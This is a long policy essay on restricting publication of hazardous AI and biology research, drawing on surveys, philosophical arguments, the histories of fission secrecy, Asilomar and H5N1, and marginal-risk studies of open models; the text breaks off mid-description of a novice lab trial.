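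Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. These laws fit AI poorly because a company can often release a badly tested model without breaking any law. SB 53 protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices the same danger would have to rely on weaker general laws. SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect AI workers across the country.

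Companies have legitimate secrets, including security details that would help thieves steal a model's weights. OpenAI dismissed three employees in 2026 for mishandling confidential information, 72news.ru reported. Without knowing what the employees disclosed, outsiders cannot tell whether the company was protecting such secrets or discouraging dissent. A law under which reports go first to a regulator avoids some of this conflict, because the regulator can judge the danger without publishing the details.

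### What researchers think should be shared

The most detailed evidence on researchers' own views comes from a survey in autumn 2019. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, invited 3,030 people whose papers had been accepted at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work at universities and had less extensive citation records.

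The survey asked whether research institutions, including companies, should practise pre-publication review of work with "some chance of adverse impacts". It described this as a discussion of the ethics of publishing that includes the senior authors, lasts at least an hour, and can lead to a real decision, such as leaving out part of the work. Asked to take the cost into account, 59% of respondents agreed, but only 20% agreed strongly. This is support for a fairly light check by colleagues, and it does not show that researchers would accept a government reviewer.

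Zhang and colleagues also asked how openly researchers should share seven parts of their work, showing each respondent three of the seven. While 84% said researchers must always share a general description of their methods, only 22% said the same of the trained model, though most of the others did not want models kept secret. On average, respondents thought researchers should be encouraged, but not required, to share models, code and training data. They thought researchers should almost always share results and detailed methods, and academics and industry researchers did not differ significantly. Frontier developers now often withhold detailed methods, contrary to what industry researchers endorsed in 2019.

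The answers also suggest that a scientist can favour publishing a method while accepting that some models should stay private. But the sharing questions were about research in general, so we cannot tell from them what respondents would have said about a model that could design a weapon.

Concern about safety has grown since the first surveys. In 2016, 47% of AI researchers wanted safety research to have more priority. The figure was 68% in 2019 and about 70% in a larger survey in 2023. The 2019 survey defined safety more broadly, which may explain part of the rise from 2016. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 56% of AI experts in the United States worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

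Researchers still oppose outright bans. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for a 2025 report. Of the respondents, 77% prioritized AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over the direct pursuit of AGI, but 70% opposed halting AGI research until people could fully control such systems. Neither survey repeated the 2019 question on pre-publication review, so they do not show whether support for it has changed.

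Some researchers now act on their views about AI. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have joined public campaigns on AI policy, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026). In 2018, Google declined to renew a military contract after about 3,000 employees signed a petition. 72news.ru reported that researchers at OpenAI helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers in several states. Researchers' influence depends on how hard they are to replace, so it could shrink if AI systems take over more of their work.

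## Arguments for and against restricting publication

In the 2019 survey, AI researchers insisted on sharing their methods far more often than their trained models. Philosophers and biologists had argued for decades about whether anyone should withhold a scientific result. The hardest cases concern true findings. In *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, Hagendorff (2019) describes these cases using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "information hazard", which means the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it.

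Researchers can release more or less of a hazardous finding. Hagendorff ranks the options from a bare idea, through a detailed paper, training data and trained models, to source code and a finished product. The more they release, the less skill a malicious user needs. Even a bare idea carries some risk, because it may suggest a plan to someone who would not have thought of it.

### The case for free inquiry

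John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who silence an opinion assume that they cannot be wrong. Scientists find errors through the kind of criticism that Mill wanted to protect. When they publish a result, rivals with a strong incentive to find mistakes can check it. Only colleagues can check a secret result, and they often share the author's assumptions and employer, so bad work can survive for years.

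Bostrom (2017) suggests in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that AI developers need outside critics more for safety than for capability. Developers soon notice when a system cannot do a task, but they get less objective feedback on whether it is safe, so they can more easily deceive themselves about safety.

Nobody can predict every use of a discovery. In 2017 Google researchers published the Transformer, a neural network design intended to improve machine translation. Chatham House counts it among the openly shared methods that have been crucial to the exchange of ideas in AI, and today's language models are built on it. A reviewer weighing the paper's benefits before publication would have missed most of them, as well as the dangers.

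Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022) point out in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research* that officials who review research have lopsided incentives. The public will blame them if they approve a paper that someone later uses in an attack, but nobody will know if they block one that would have led to a cure. Officials will therefore tend to overestimate harm and underestimate benefits. Scientists who cannot predict what the officials will object to may then avoid whole subjects, including harmless ones.

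Some officials also abuse the power to censor. Governments that persecute their opponents routinely claim that the opponents' speech is dangerous. Such abuse happens in democracies as well. In 2003, officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to suppress data on past temperatures and on the human causes of climate change.

### The case for limits

Mill's argument about error gives little reason to publish a dangerous recipe, because the recipe is dangerous only if it is correct. Evans and colleagues imagine a laboratory that discovers an easy way to make a pathogen as contagious, deadly and untreatable as smallpox. If other scientists confirmed that the method worked, that would only make it more useful to an attacker.

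The laboratory also cannot take the method back once it has published it. If it withholds the method, people may die of a disease that the research would have helped to cure, but the laboratory can still publish next year if it decides that waiting was a mistake.

The people whom publication puts at risk have usually not agreed to that risk. A volunteer in a medical trial can refuse to take part, but someone who catches an engineered virus had no say in whether to publish the instructions for making it. Scientists gain reputation and better jobs from publishing, and journals gain readers, while the harm to everyone else is an externality.

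Supporters of these arguments must still explain why the same reasoning would not let a government ban political speech it calls dangerous. Evans and colleagues answer with a theory that the philosopher Thomas Scanlon published in 1972 and later revised. The test is whether free and equal citizens could reasonably refuse to live under a restriction. They could accept a ban on bomb-making instructions, since they would remain free to make up their own minds about politics. But they could reasonably refuse a ban on revolutionary arguments, even if it prevented as much violence, because the government would be deciding which opinions they may hear.

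Under this test, a government could restrict the smallpox recipe but not the climate data. AI research is often harder to classify. Instructions for defeating a particular safeguard resemble the smallpox recipe, but a better way of training models has many uses, and its danger depends on what people later build with it.

### What attackers and defenders gain

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out how to compare what a paper gives to people who want to misuse a technology with what it gives to those who want to prevent misuse. They start with the attackers:

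1. Would attackers get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other? If so, publication adds little.
2. Could they use it? They have to understand the paper, and they may also need money, equipment or further knowledge.
3. Could they turn defensive knowledge into an attack? A description of how to detect AI-written text can also teach people how to avoid detection.

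Publication most benefits people who can use a finding but could not have made it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". An original insight mostly helps skilled attackers. Published code helps less skilled ones, since experts could rebuild it from the paper. Model weights help people who could not afford the training.

For defenders, the comparison depends on four things:

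1. whether they already knew about the danger;
2. how many more people will work on a solution after publication;
3. whether an effective solution exists;
4. how cheaply it can reach everyone who needs it.

When a researcher finds a flaw in a web browser, attackers may well find it too, because finding a software flaw is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. The browser's maker can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and most users' computers install it automatically. Telling the maker first and the public later therefore helps defenders a lot while giving attackers little.

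Publishing a better method of imitating voices would help attackers more than defenders. Criminals have already used artificial speech to pose as a company's chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful, almost universal and impossible to fix with a software patch. Software might detect a fake voice, but someone would have to monitor private calls, and the software would sometimes flag real speakers. Attackers could also train their own system to evade the detector. The large technology companies that might build defences would gain less from publication because they employ many AI researchers and could probably have discovered the method themselves, while most fraudsters could not.

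Many physical weaknesses are also expensive to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace such systems, building by building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, although he had followed a custom of disclosing flaws that made sense in computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI researchers adopted this custom too quickly when they argued over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first withheld.

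"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" tentatively concludes that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publication does in computer security. The paper reasons from examples and does not measure how often this happens. It also leaves out the other benefits of science, such as economic growth, so research that helps attackers more than defenders could still be worth publishing.

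AI misuse has changed since 2020. A model that can find flaws in software threatens systems that people can patch, so this case is closer to the browser than to the telephone. But organisations that are slow to install patches would remain vulnerable to a model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

### Short-term and long-term effects of openness

Bostrom's 2017 paper covers more than deliberate misuse. At the time, the leading companies regularly presented their latest work at conferences, and he described their openness as high but not maximal. He asked what would happen if they published even more of their code and ideas.

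Bostrom expected openness to bring mostly benefits in the short term, because people can copy software and ideas at almost no cost, so more of them would use existing techniques. Over a longer period, the effect on new research also matters, and it depends on who chooses openness. A single laboratory that decides to publish more would probably speed up progress, but a law or custom that made every company publish might slow it down, because companies that earn less from their ideas may invest less in research. They would still have some reasons to invest, including a head start over imitators and the ability to recruit scientists who want to publish. Bostrom judged that faster progress would be good on balance in both periods, partly because self-driving vehicles might prevent many of the 1.2 million road deaths each year.

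His long-term analysis concerns AI at or above human level. Developers would have to make such a system do what they intend, which he calls the control problem. Suppose they can build the safeguards only after finishing the rest of the system, and that this takes six months. A developer with a year's lead can do the work and stay ahead. If everyone has the same algorithms, the leader may not have six months to spare, and a careless rival will overtake it. The same problem arises if a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. The argument assumes that sharing algorithms narrows the lead. If it does, the danger resembles the one in the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, where teams that know each other's capabilities take fewer precautions when the lead is smaller.

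Bostrom's other long-term concern is how people would use the power that such AI gave them. Openness makes it less likely that one company or small group will keep the benefits for itself. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI, and Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, considered the fear of concentrated power justified. But when many independent groups have a powerful technology, they may find it harder to agree on limits. If attack is easier than defence, each additional group raises the chance that someone will attack.

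In a simplified model from Bostrom's notes, secrecy favours large laboratories. Suppose building advanced AI takes three key ideas and a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each one in a given period. The researcher's chance of finding all three is 0.1³, or 0.1%. A team of ten has a 65% chance of finding each idea and a 28% chance of finding all three, so it is about 276 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If other scientists had already published two of the ideas, the team would be only 6.5 times as likely to succeed. The model leaves out computing power, which now gives large companies an advantage even when the ideas are public.

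Bostrom's conclusions differ by what a developer shares:

- **Safety techniques:** sharing them is clearly good, provided that it does not reveal too much else.
- **Goals and governance:** openness is generally good, because rivals who expect to share the benefits have less reason to rush.
- **Capabilities:** openness helps society prepare but may intensify the race.
- **Science and code:** openness is useful while advanced AI is far off and more dangerous near the end.

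A laboratory could therefore publish openly at first and restrict publication later, but then its early openness would not guarantee that it would share the benefits of advanced AI. OpenAI has roughly followed this course, though it cited competition as well as safety. Safety techniques are also hard to separate from other AI research, since some of them make a model more useful.

Part of the disagreement is about values. People who care mainly about those alive today have a strong reason to want AI's benefits soon, while people who give equal weight to future generations will care more about avoiding a permanent catastrophe, even if that means a long delay.

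### The unilateralist's curse

Researchers may publish harmful results too often even if nobody gains from it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several groups that can each take the same step alone and that all want what is best for everyone. Each group estimates the value of the step with some error, so the most optimistic estimate determines whether anyone takes it. Many landowners could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, for instance, but it took only one, Thomas Austin, to think it a good idea. He imported a dozen or two in 1859, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

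If each of N groups has an independent probability p of wrongly judging a harmful result safe, the chance that at least one will publish it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If there are ten groups and p is 10%, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. With two groups it is 19%, and with twenty it is 88%. Self-interest increases the risk. If the hope of a prize or a sale raised p to 20%, the chance with ten groups would be 89%.

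Bostrom and colleagues propose that a group in this position should become less willing to act alone. It can share its evidence with the others, although this may spread the disputed information. It can demand stronger evidence of benefit as the number of groups grows. Or it can follow a law or a majority vote while still disagreeing.

A rule of unanimity would produce the opposite error. Suppose that a result is useful and that each group has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous. If any group can veto publication, the ten groups will suppress the result with a probability of 65%. Other rules can be compared in the same way:

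| Rule for ten groups | Chance that a harmful result comes out | Chance that a useful result stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Any group may publish | 65% | Almost 0% |
| One group, chosen in advance, decides | 10% | 10% |
| At least six groups must agree to publish | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| All ten groups must agree to publish | Almost 0% | 65% |

Voting does so well here only because the groups make independent mistakes. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives the example of a population in which 90% of people take their opinions from one guru, so the majority reflects a single judgement. Ten laboratories that relied on the same flawed risk assessment would also be right or wrong together, and a vote would be no better than letting one of them decide.

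Groups can also suppress useful work without a formal veto. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) describes how English physicians rejected variolation, an early form of inoculation against smallpox that Lady Mary Wortley Montagu had promoted. One practitioner, Maitland, knew that it worked but still avoided performing it. The physicians feared criticism for adopting a new treatment and changed their minds only when one of the most powerful figures in the country supported it.

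Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge a similar objection to their own proposal, that it could have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War. Most officials with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. They reply that people may remember the successes of such rebels better than their failures, and that a vote could include outsiders. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that loyalty, lost funding and the punishment of dissenters already discourage people from acting alone, so adding a rule of conformity could restrain them too much. Bostrom and colleagues think such pressures have weakened in science, which now rewards originality. Commercial AI has pressures both to release and to withhold, since companies hurry to release products but often delay papers.

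### Who should decide

Evans and colleagues argue that scientists are often poorly placed to judge security risks. A biologist may not know which groups are trying to build a weapon, and that information may be classified. Scientists' careers also depend on publishing.

Officials may know who wants a weapon but not whether a new method would help to make one, how difficult the missing steps are, or what useful research a restriction would stop. In AI, companies hold much of that technical knowledge, and they could profit from either releasing a result or keeping it secret. A sound decision therefore requires knowledge of both the threats and the technology, and a decision-maker with no stake in the outcome.

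Evans and colleagues want reviewers to be independent of the agencies that fund research and of politicians who fear blame at the next election. They criticise an American biosecurity board because the National Institutes of Health chose its members and also funded some of the research it advised on. An AI company that reviews its own papers has the same conflict of interest. They would also let reviewers suppress a finding only if the restriction serves a compelling purpose, covers no more than that purpose requires, and is the mildest measure that works.

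A restriction on publication can be narrow and temporary. Researchers who discovered what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin agreed to withhold its genetic sequence until an antitoxin was known. They published the sequence in June 2015, after an existing antitoxin proved effective. An AI researcher could similarly withhold a way around a model's safeguards until the flaw is fixed. But nobody knows when there will be a fix for voice imitation, so a delay in publishing that research could become permanent.

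The people who would suffer the harm also have a claim to take part in the decision. Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which two of three groups favour an action that almost all of the millions affected oppose. They add that a vote limited to those able to act leaves out anyone who never developed the ability because they thought it too dangerous. In AI, a laboratory that had avoided a risky line of research would have no vote on whether to publish the results.

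### The facts on which the dispute turns

Whittlestone and Ovadya attribute most disagreements over publication to different beliefs about the risks of publishing and of restricting publication, whether restriction works, and how soon more dangerous systems will arrive. People who value both openness and safety can therefore disagree without either side being careless or authoritarian.

The risk of publishing depends on how much a finding adds to what attackers can already do, and on whether defenders can repair the weakness in time. Researchers can measure the first by giving some people access to a model and comparing them with others who have only ordinary tools. They should also consider what the work will lead to. Critics of OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 said that its text was too hard to steer for a disinformation campaign, but Shevlane and Dafoe point out that later research had already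 begun to make such text easier to steer. The argument against restriction is that secrecy would delay cures, defences and corrections, and would leave power with a few rich companies and countries.

Whether restriction works depends largely on how many other groups can produce the same result and whether they would also withhold it. Two master's students at Brown University published their own version of GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe nevertheless advise researchers to ignore the possibility that someone else will publish anyway, and to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That advice suits a rule that binds everyone, but a laboratory acting alone may achieve only a short delay, which is useful if defenders can use the time. Evans and colleagues would in principle accept restricting a finding that could kill billions of people, even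 if restriction offered only limited protection.

In 2019, the timing of more dangerous systems was still largely a matter of prediction. OpenAI has since rated Astra "Critical" for hacking, so the timing of that risk is now partly known. For biological weapons, much depends on how far current models help people who lack laboratory skills.

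## Restrictions in nuclear physics and biology

Physicists had to decide in 1939 whether to withhold findings that might lead to an atomic bomb. Biologists have faced similar decisions several times since. Some of their restrictions lasted for years, while others failed within weeks.

### Nuclear fission, 1939–1942

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, worried about a nuclear chain reaction before anyone knew how to start one. In such a reaction, a neutron (a particle found in atomic nuclei) splits an atom, which releases more neutrons that split further atoms. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Szilard proposed in 1935 that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. British physicists found secrecy alien, and because Szilard had patented his ideas, they also suspected that he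 wanted to make money.

In December 1938 chemists in Germany discovered that neutrons can split uranium. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission research secret. Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and answered "Nuts!" On February 2, 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that he might later ask him not to publish. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work but did not mention secrecy. Joliot's team had good reason to think that Fermi would publish, and in March it announced that fission releases neutrons.

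By the end of that month, Szilard and his friends had a workable plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Columbia had already asked the *Physical Review* to hold its papers, and two leading British physicists supported the plan. Fermi disliked it but agreed to follow the majority.

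Joliot refused in early April. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and his team doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, the team might struggle to get money to develop industrial nuclear power. The team expected copies of the papers to reach Germany anyway. On April 22 it published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support uranium research.

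Weart found that Joliot's group in Paris and Fermi's in New York were the only two doing this kind of experiment. An agreement between them might have delayed the news considerably, but both men believed that laboratories everywhere were working on the question.

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. The following spring, Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite, a form of carbon, could slow the neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the measurement, but he complied after a senior colleague, George Pegram, also asked him to.

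German physicists measured carbon later that year and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water instead and never had enough of it. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's result could conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is possible, but Germany decided in 1942 not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale, and a graphite reactor might not have changed that decision. Secrecy had a drawback for the Allies too, because British physicists continued to regard carbon as an unlikely choice.

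In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium, a bomb material, because they had not seen the connection with fission. Other scientists protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee he led. The committee cleared harmless papers for publication and circulated sensitive ones only to a limited group of researchers. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit. Within weeks, the committee controlled all American publications on fission, with no government participation.

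Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because German troops were defeating France as he wrote his letters. His task was also easier because nearly all important American physics papers passed through one journal, the *Physical Review*, and authors did not have to give up credit for their discoveries.

The committee could not hide that papers had stopped appearing. In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, searched a university library for responses to his work on uranium. He found none and noticed that the best-known American nuclear physicists were no longer publishing on fission. He correctly inferred that the United States was building a bomb, though the missing papers gave him no information about how to build a reactor. He wrote to Stalin, but his letter was probably not decisive, since Soviet spies had already obtained reports on the British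 project.

After the war, the Atomic Energy Act turned nuclear secrecy into law. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* reports that former Manhattan Project scientists objected that there was "no secret to be kept". They argued that Soviet scientists could discover the same physics and that secrecy would at best slow them slightly. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, with help from spies. A delay of a few years was all that Breit's committee had needed, but it was little use for keeping a permanent monopoly.

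### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and have bacteria copy it. Some feared that bacteria carrying this recombinant DNA might spread cancer or antibiotic resistance. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiments. The first would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the second would insert DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. No law backed the request, but biologists generally observed it.

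About 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, with lawyers and journalists present. They agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research, with stricter safeguards for experiments judged riskier. The safeguards ranged from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed facilities, and researchers would use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The scientists deferred the most dangerous experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

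In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, issued guidelines based on this agreement. Researchers who wanted to study the genes of cancer viruses were among those most affected, because the first guidelines required facilities that few of them had. The NIH began relaxing the rules within three years, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only basic precautions. Tests had found less danger than Berg's group feared, and nobody had traced an outbreak to the research.

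The guidelines still apply to institutions with NIH funding, which must have a biosafety committee, according to NIH (2026). NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing the guidelines with a policy that would cover all biohazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk research.

Commercial biotechnology came mostly after Asilomar. Genentech, one of the first companies in the field, was founded in 1976, and its bacterial insulin reached the market in 1982. Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, so some people already saw its commercial value. But nobody had to withdraw a product that was earning money. Scientists who accepted the moratorium gave up several months of research.

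States that wanted weapons did not share their restraint. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly ran a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. According to *Blurred lines* (Anand, 2025), the programme often genetically modified pathogens to make them more virulent. The organisers of Asilomar had left biological weapons off the agenda, so the meeting's success was limited to preventing accidents.

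### The H5N1 papers

The H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each created a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The NIH had funded both projects. The researchers wanted to know which mutations in wild viruses would signal a pandemic.

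That December the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the methods and mutations. The board had no legal authority, but scientists who ignore its advice may lose federal funding, according to FAS's *Dual Use Research*. In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to stop similar experiments for 60 days, then extended the pause to a year.

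Public health officials would still have needed the missing details to look for dangerous mutations, so there had to be a system for giving them only to "responsible scientists". FAS asks who would choose these scientists and by what standard. Officials never set up a workable system. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication, and the researchers revised their papers to clarify that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. In March the board reversed its position, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Anand calls the original request "a rare instance of pre-publication censorship in science", but both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

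The Dutch government had a stronger legal tool in export controls. It treated sending Fouchier's manuscript abroad as an export of dual-use technology and required a licence. Fouchier applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, rejecting the argument that the work was exempt as basic research. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether the exemption applied.

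The advisory board stepped in only after the experiments were finished, Fouchier had described his results at a conference, and reviewers had read the manuscripts. A check before the NIH funded the work could have prevented the problem and made it unnecessary to try to hide the results.

### From funding pauses to a funding ban

The US government moved its controls to that earlier stage. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu at federal laboratories, it paused new funding for some gain-of-function research. The pause covered experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread through the air among mammals. The NIH stopped 21 projects and later exempted 10. The government ended the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for work on potential pandemic pathogens.

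A policy issued in May 2024 would have extended oversight of dual-use research to more pathogens from May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research and called for a replacement policy within 120 days.

The replacement policy took more than 14 months. The United States Government (2026) issued it on July 20. It bars federal agencies from funding work that is likely to produce any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. These outcomes include making a pathogen easier to spread or harder to treat, and recreating an extinct one. A new independent body must review work that only has the potential to produce such an outcome. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The earlier rules relied mainly on lists of pathogens, while the new policy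 can apply to any biological agent, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*.

The broader definition covers dangers that a list would miss, but it makes it harder for scientists to know in advance what is allowed. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026). The immunologist Gigi Gronvall said it was meant to have a chilling effect on all research into infectious disease. About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. They will remain suspended until agencies have issued guidance and the new reviews are in place. The policy sets two deadlines for this guidance, mid-November 2026 and mid-January 2027.

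A suspension can also deprive a country of expertise it later needs. Letourneur, Binder and Dupont point out that research on anthrax in the 1990s was useful when someone posted anthrax to American officials and journalists in 2001. They prefer committees of fellow scientists that follow risky projects from the start and suggest safer methods. Such committees know the work well, but they depend on researchers being honest about it.

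The ban does not cover privately funded research, although institutions with federal life sciences funding must report it. Jones Day (2026) noted on November 17 that the government would need a new law to stop all such work. The ban also exempts most purely computational research, even when scientists use software to design new biological agents. *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (Nextgov, 2026) reported that a group of officials will monitor AI in biology instead.

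The government has a separate control at the point where a design becomes a physical object. Companies that sell DNA by mail screen their orders for dangerous sequences. From October 13, 2026, a federal standard required them to look for sequences with dangerous functions, not only those that resemble known threats. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reports that the promised guidance on how to do this had not appeared eleven days before the deadline.

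### How AI compares

Restraint is easier when few groups can do the work, as with fission in early 1939 and H5N1 in 2011. Frontier AI also has few developers, so an agreement on training the largest models would need few participants, though some would be Chinese. Research papers are harder to control because thousands of people can build on a published AI method and post their results online without a journal. An AI version of Breit's committee therefore couldn't rely on journal editors to hold papers back.

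In some respects, inspectors could detect AI development more easily than biological research. Anand notes that the Soviet Union hid the extent of its biological weapons programme for decades, even though American and British scientists visited. A data centre large enough to train a frontier model is much harder to hide than a laboratory. But an outsider cannot easily tell whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers, and someone who retrains an open-weight model needs far less equipment. The H5N1 experiments came to the board's attention because the researchers wanted to publish. An AI company that uses a discovery only internally may never give outsiders a similar chance to review it.

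AI differs most from fission in its barriers to entry. A government that read Joliot's paper still needed uranium, large factories and years of work to make a bomb. Training a frontier model is also extremely expensive, but someone who downloads its weights gets the finished product. The case for restricting weights is therefore stronger than the case for restricting papers. Biology lies between fission and AI, because someone with a virus's genetic sequence still needs materials and laboratory skill to make the virus.

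Commercial interest makes a moratorium like the one in 1974 much less likely in AI. Joliot's team was reluctant to risk funding for an industry that did not yet exist, while AI developers already earn tens of billions of dollars a year. Governments also have less influence over AI developers' budgets. A ban on federal funding can stop much of American biology research, but in AI it would mainly affect universities, and frontier developers could continue with private money. The ban might even increase their lead over independent researchers.

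Asilomar also shows how to relax a rule. Biologists began with strict safeguards, tested the danger and removed the precautions they no longer needed. Anthropic borrowed the idea of graded levels from biosafety for its safety framework. But evidence that one AI model is safe is only weak evidence that a more capable successor will be, so regulators may have to tighten the rules as the field advances.

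### Secrets that never came out

The known cases may make secrecy look less effective than it is, because historians can only study restrictions that someone eventually revealed. Weart had to piece together the story of fission secrecy from private papers and interviews more than 30 years later. A public dispute such as the one over H5N1 is much easier to find. If researchers agreed not to publish a dangerous finding and nobody else discovered it, the case would not appear in any history.

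Other gaps in the record could make restrictions look more effective. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed secret too, so for years restraint in biology seemed more widespread than it was. The harm done by secrecy is also hard to see, since nobody can count the treatments that a suspended project would have produced.

Keeping an idea secret may not stop it from spreading, even if it never leaks, because others can discover it independently. Between 1970 and 1974, mathematicians at the British intelligence agency GCHQ invented public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. The agency kept this secret until 1997, but American researchers had independently published the same ideas by 1977. If an AI company conceals a dangerous method, a rival could find the same method and also keep it secret, so the first company would not know.

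## Experiments on the risk added by open models

Withholding a model's weights prevents harm only if attackers cannot get similar help from another model, a search engine or a textbook. The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a test for it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*.

### The marginal-risk test

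To satisfy the test, a study of misuse has to cover six things:

1. the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources;
2. how much of this misuse already happens without open models;
3. the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal laws;
4. evidence that open models add to the misuse in spite of those defences;
5. how easily new defences could contain the added risk;
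6. the study's own assumptions and uncertainties.

The fourth step depends on the baseline. An open model that gives accurate information about a virus adds little risk if the same information is on Wikipedia. A developer choosing between publishing the weights and selling access should compare the open model with the closed one. That comparison has to include the ways people get around a closed model's safeguards, or it will exaggerate the difference.

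Kapoor and colleagues examined two examples. The first was sexual images of real people made without their consent. These existed long before open models, and a single bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them. But people could adapt open image models to depict a particular person and run them on a phone, so the marginal risk was considerable. The second was the automated search for software flaws, where they judged the marginal risk low in 2024 because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use the new models too. This judgement assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Open models have since become much better at hacking, so the judgement needs testing again.

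Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. None of the six could show on its own that open models added risk, though being incomplete did not make them wrong. Some of Kapoor's group worked for Meta and Hugging Face, which benefit from open models, but readers can check the group's criticism against the studies. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026), most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with a baseline.

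### Novices in a laboratory

A large trial tested whether adding AI models to internet access helps people with almost no laboratory training. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people).

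Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was of a type not known to cause disease. Participants had safety training but no instructions for the experiments, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had used AI.

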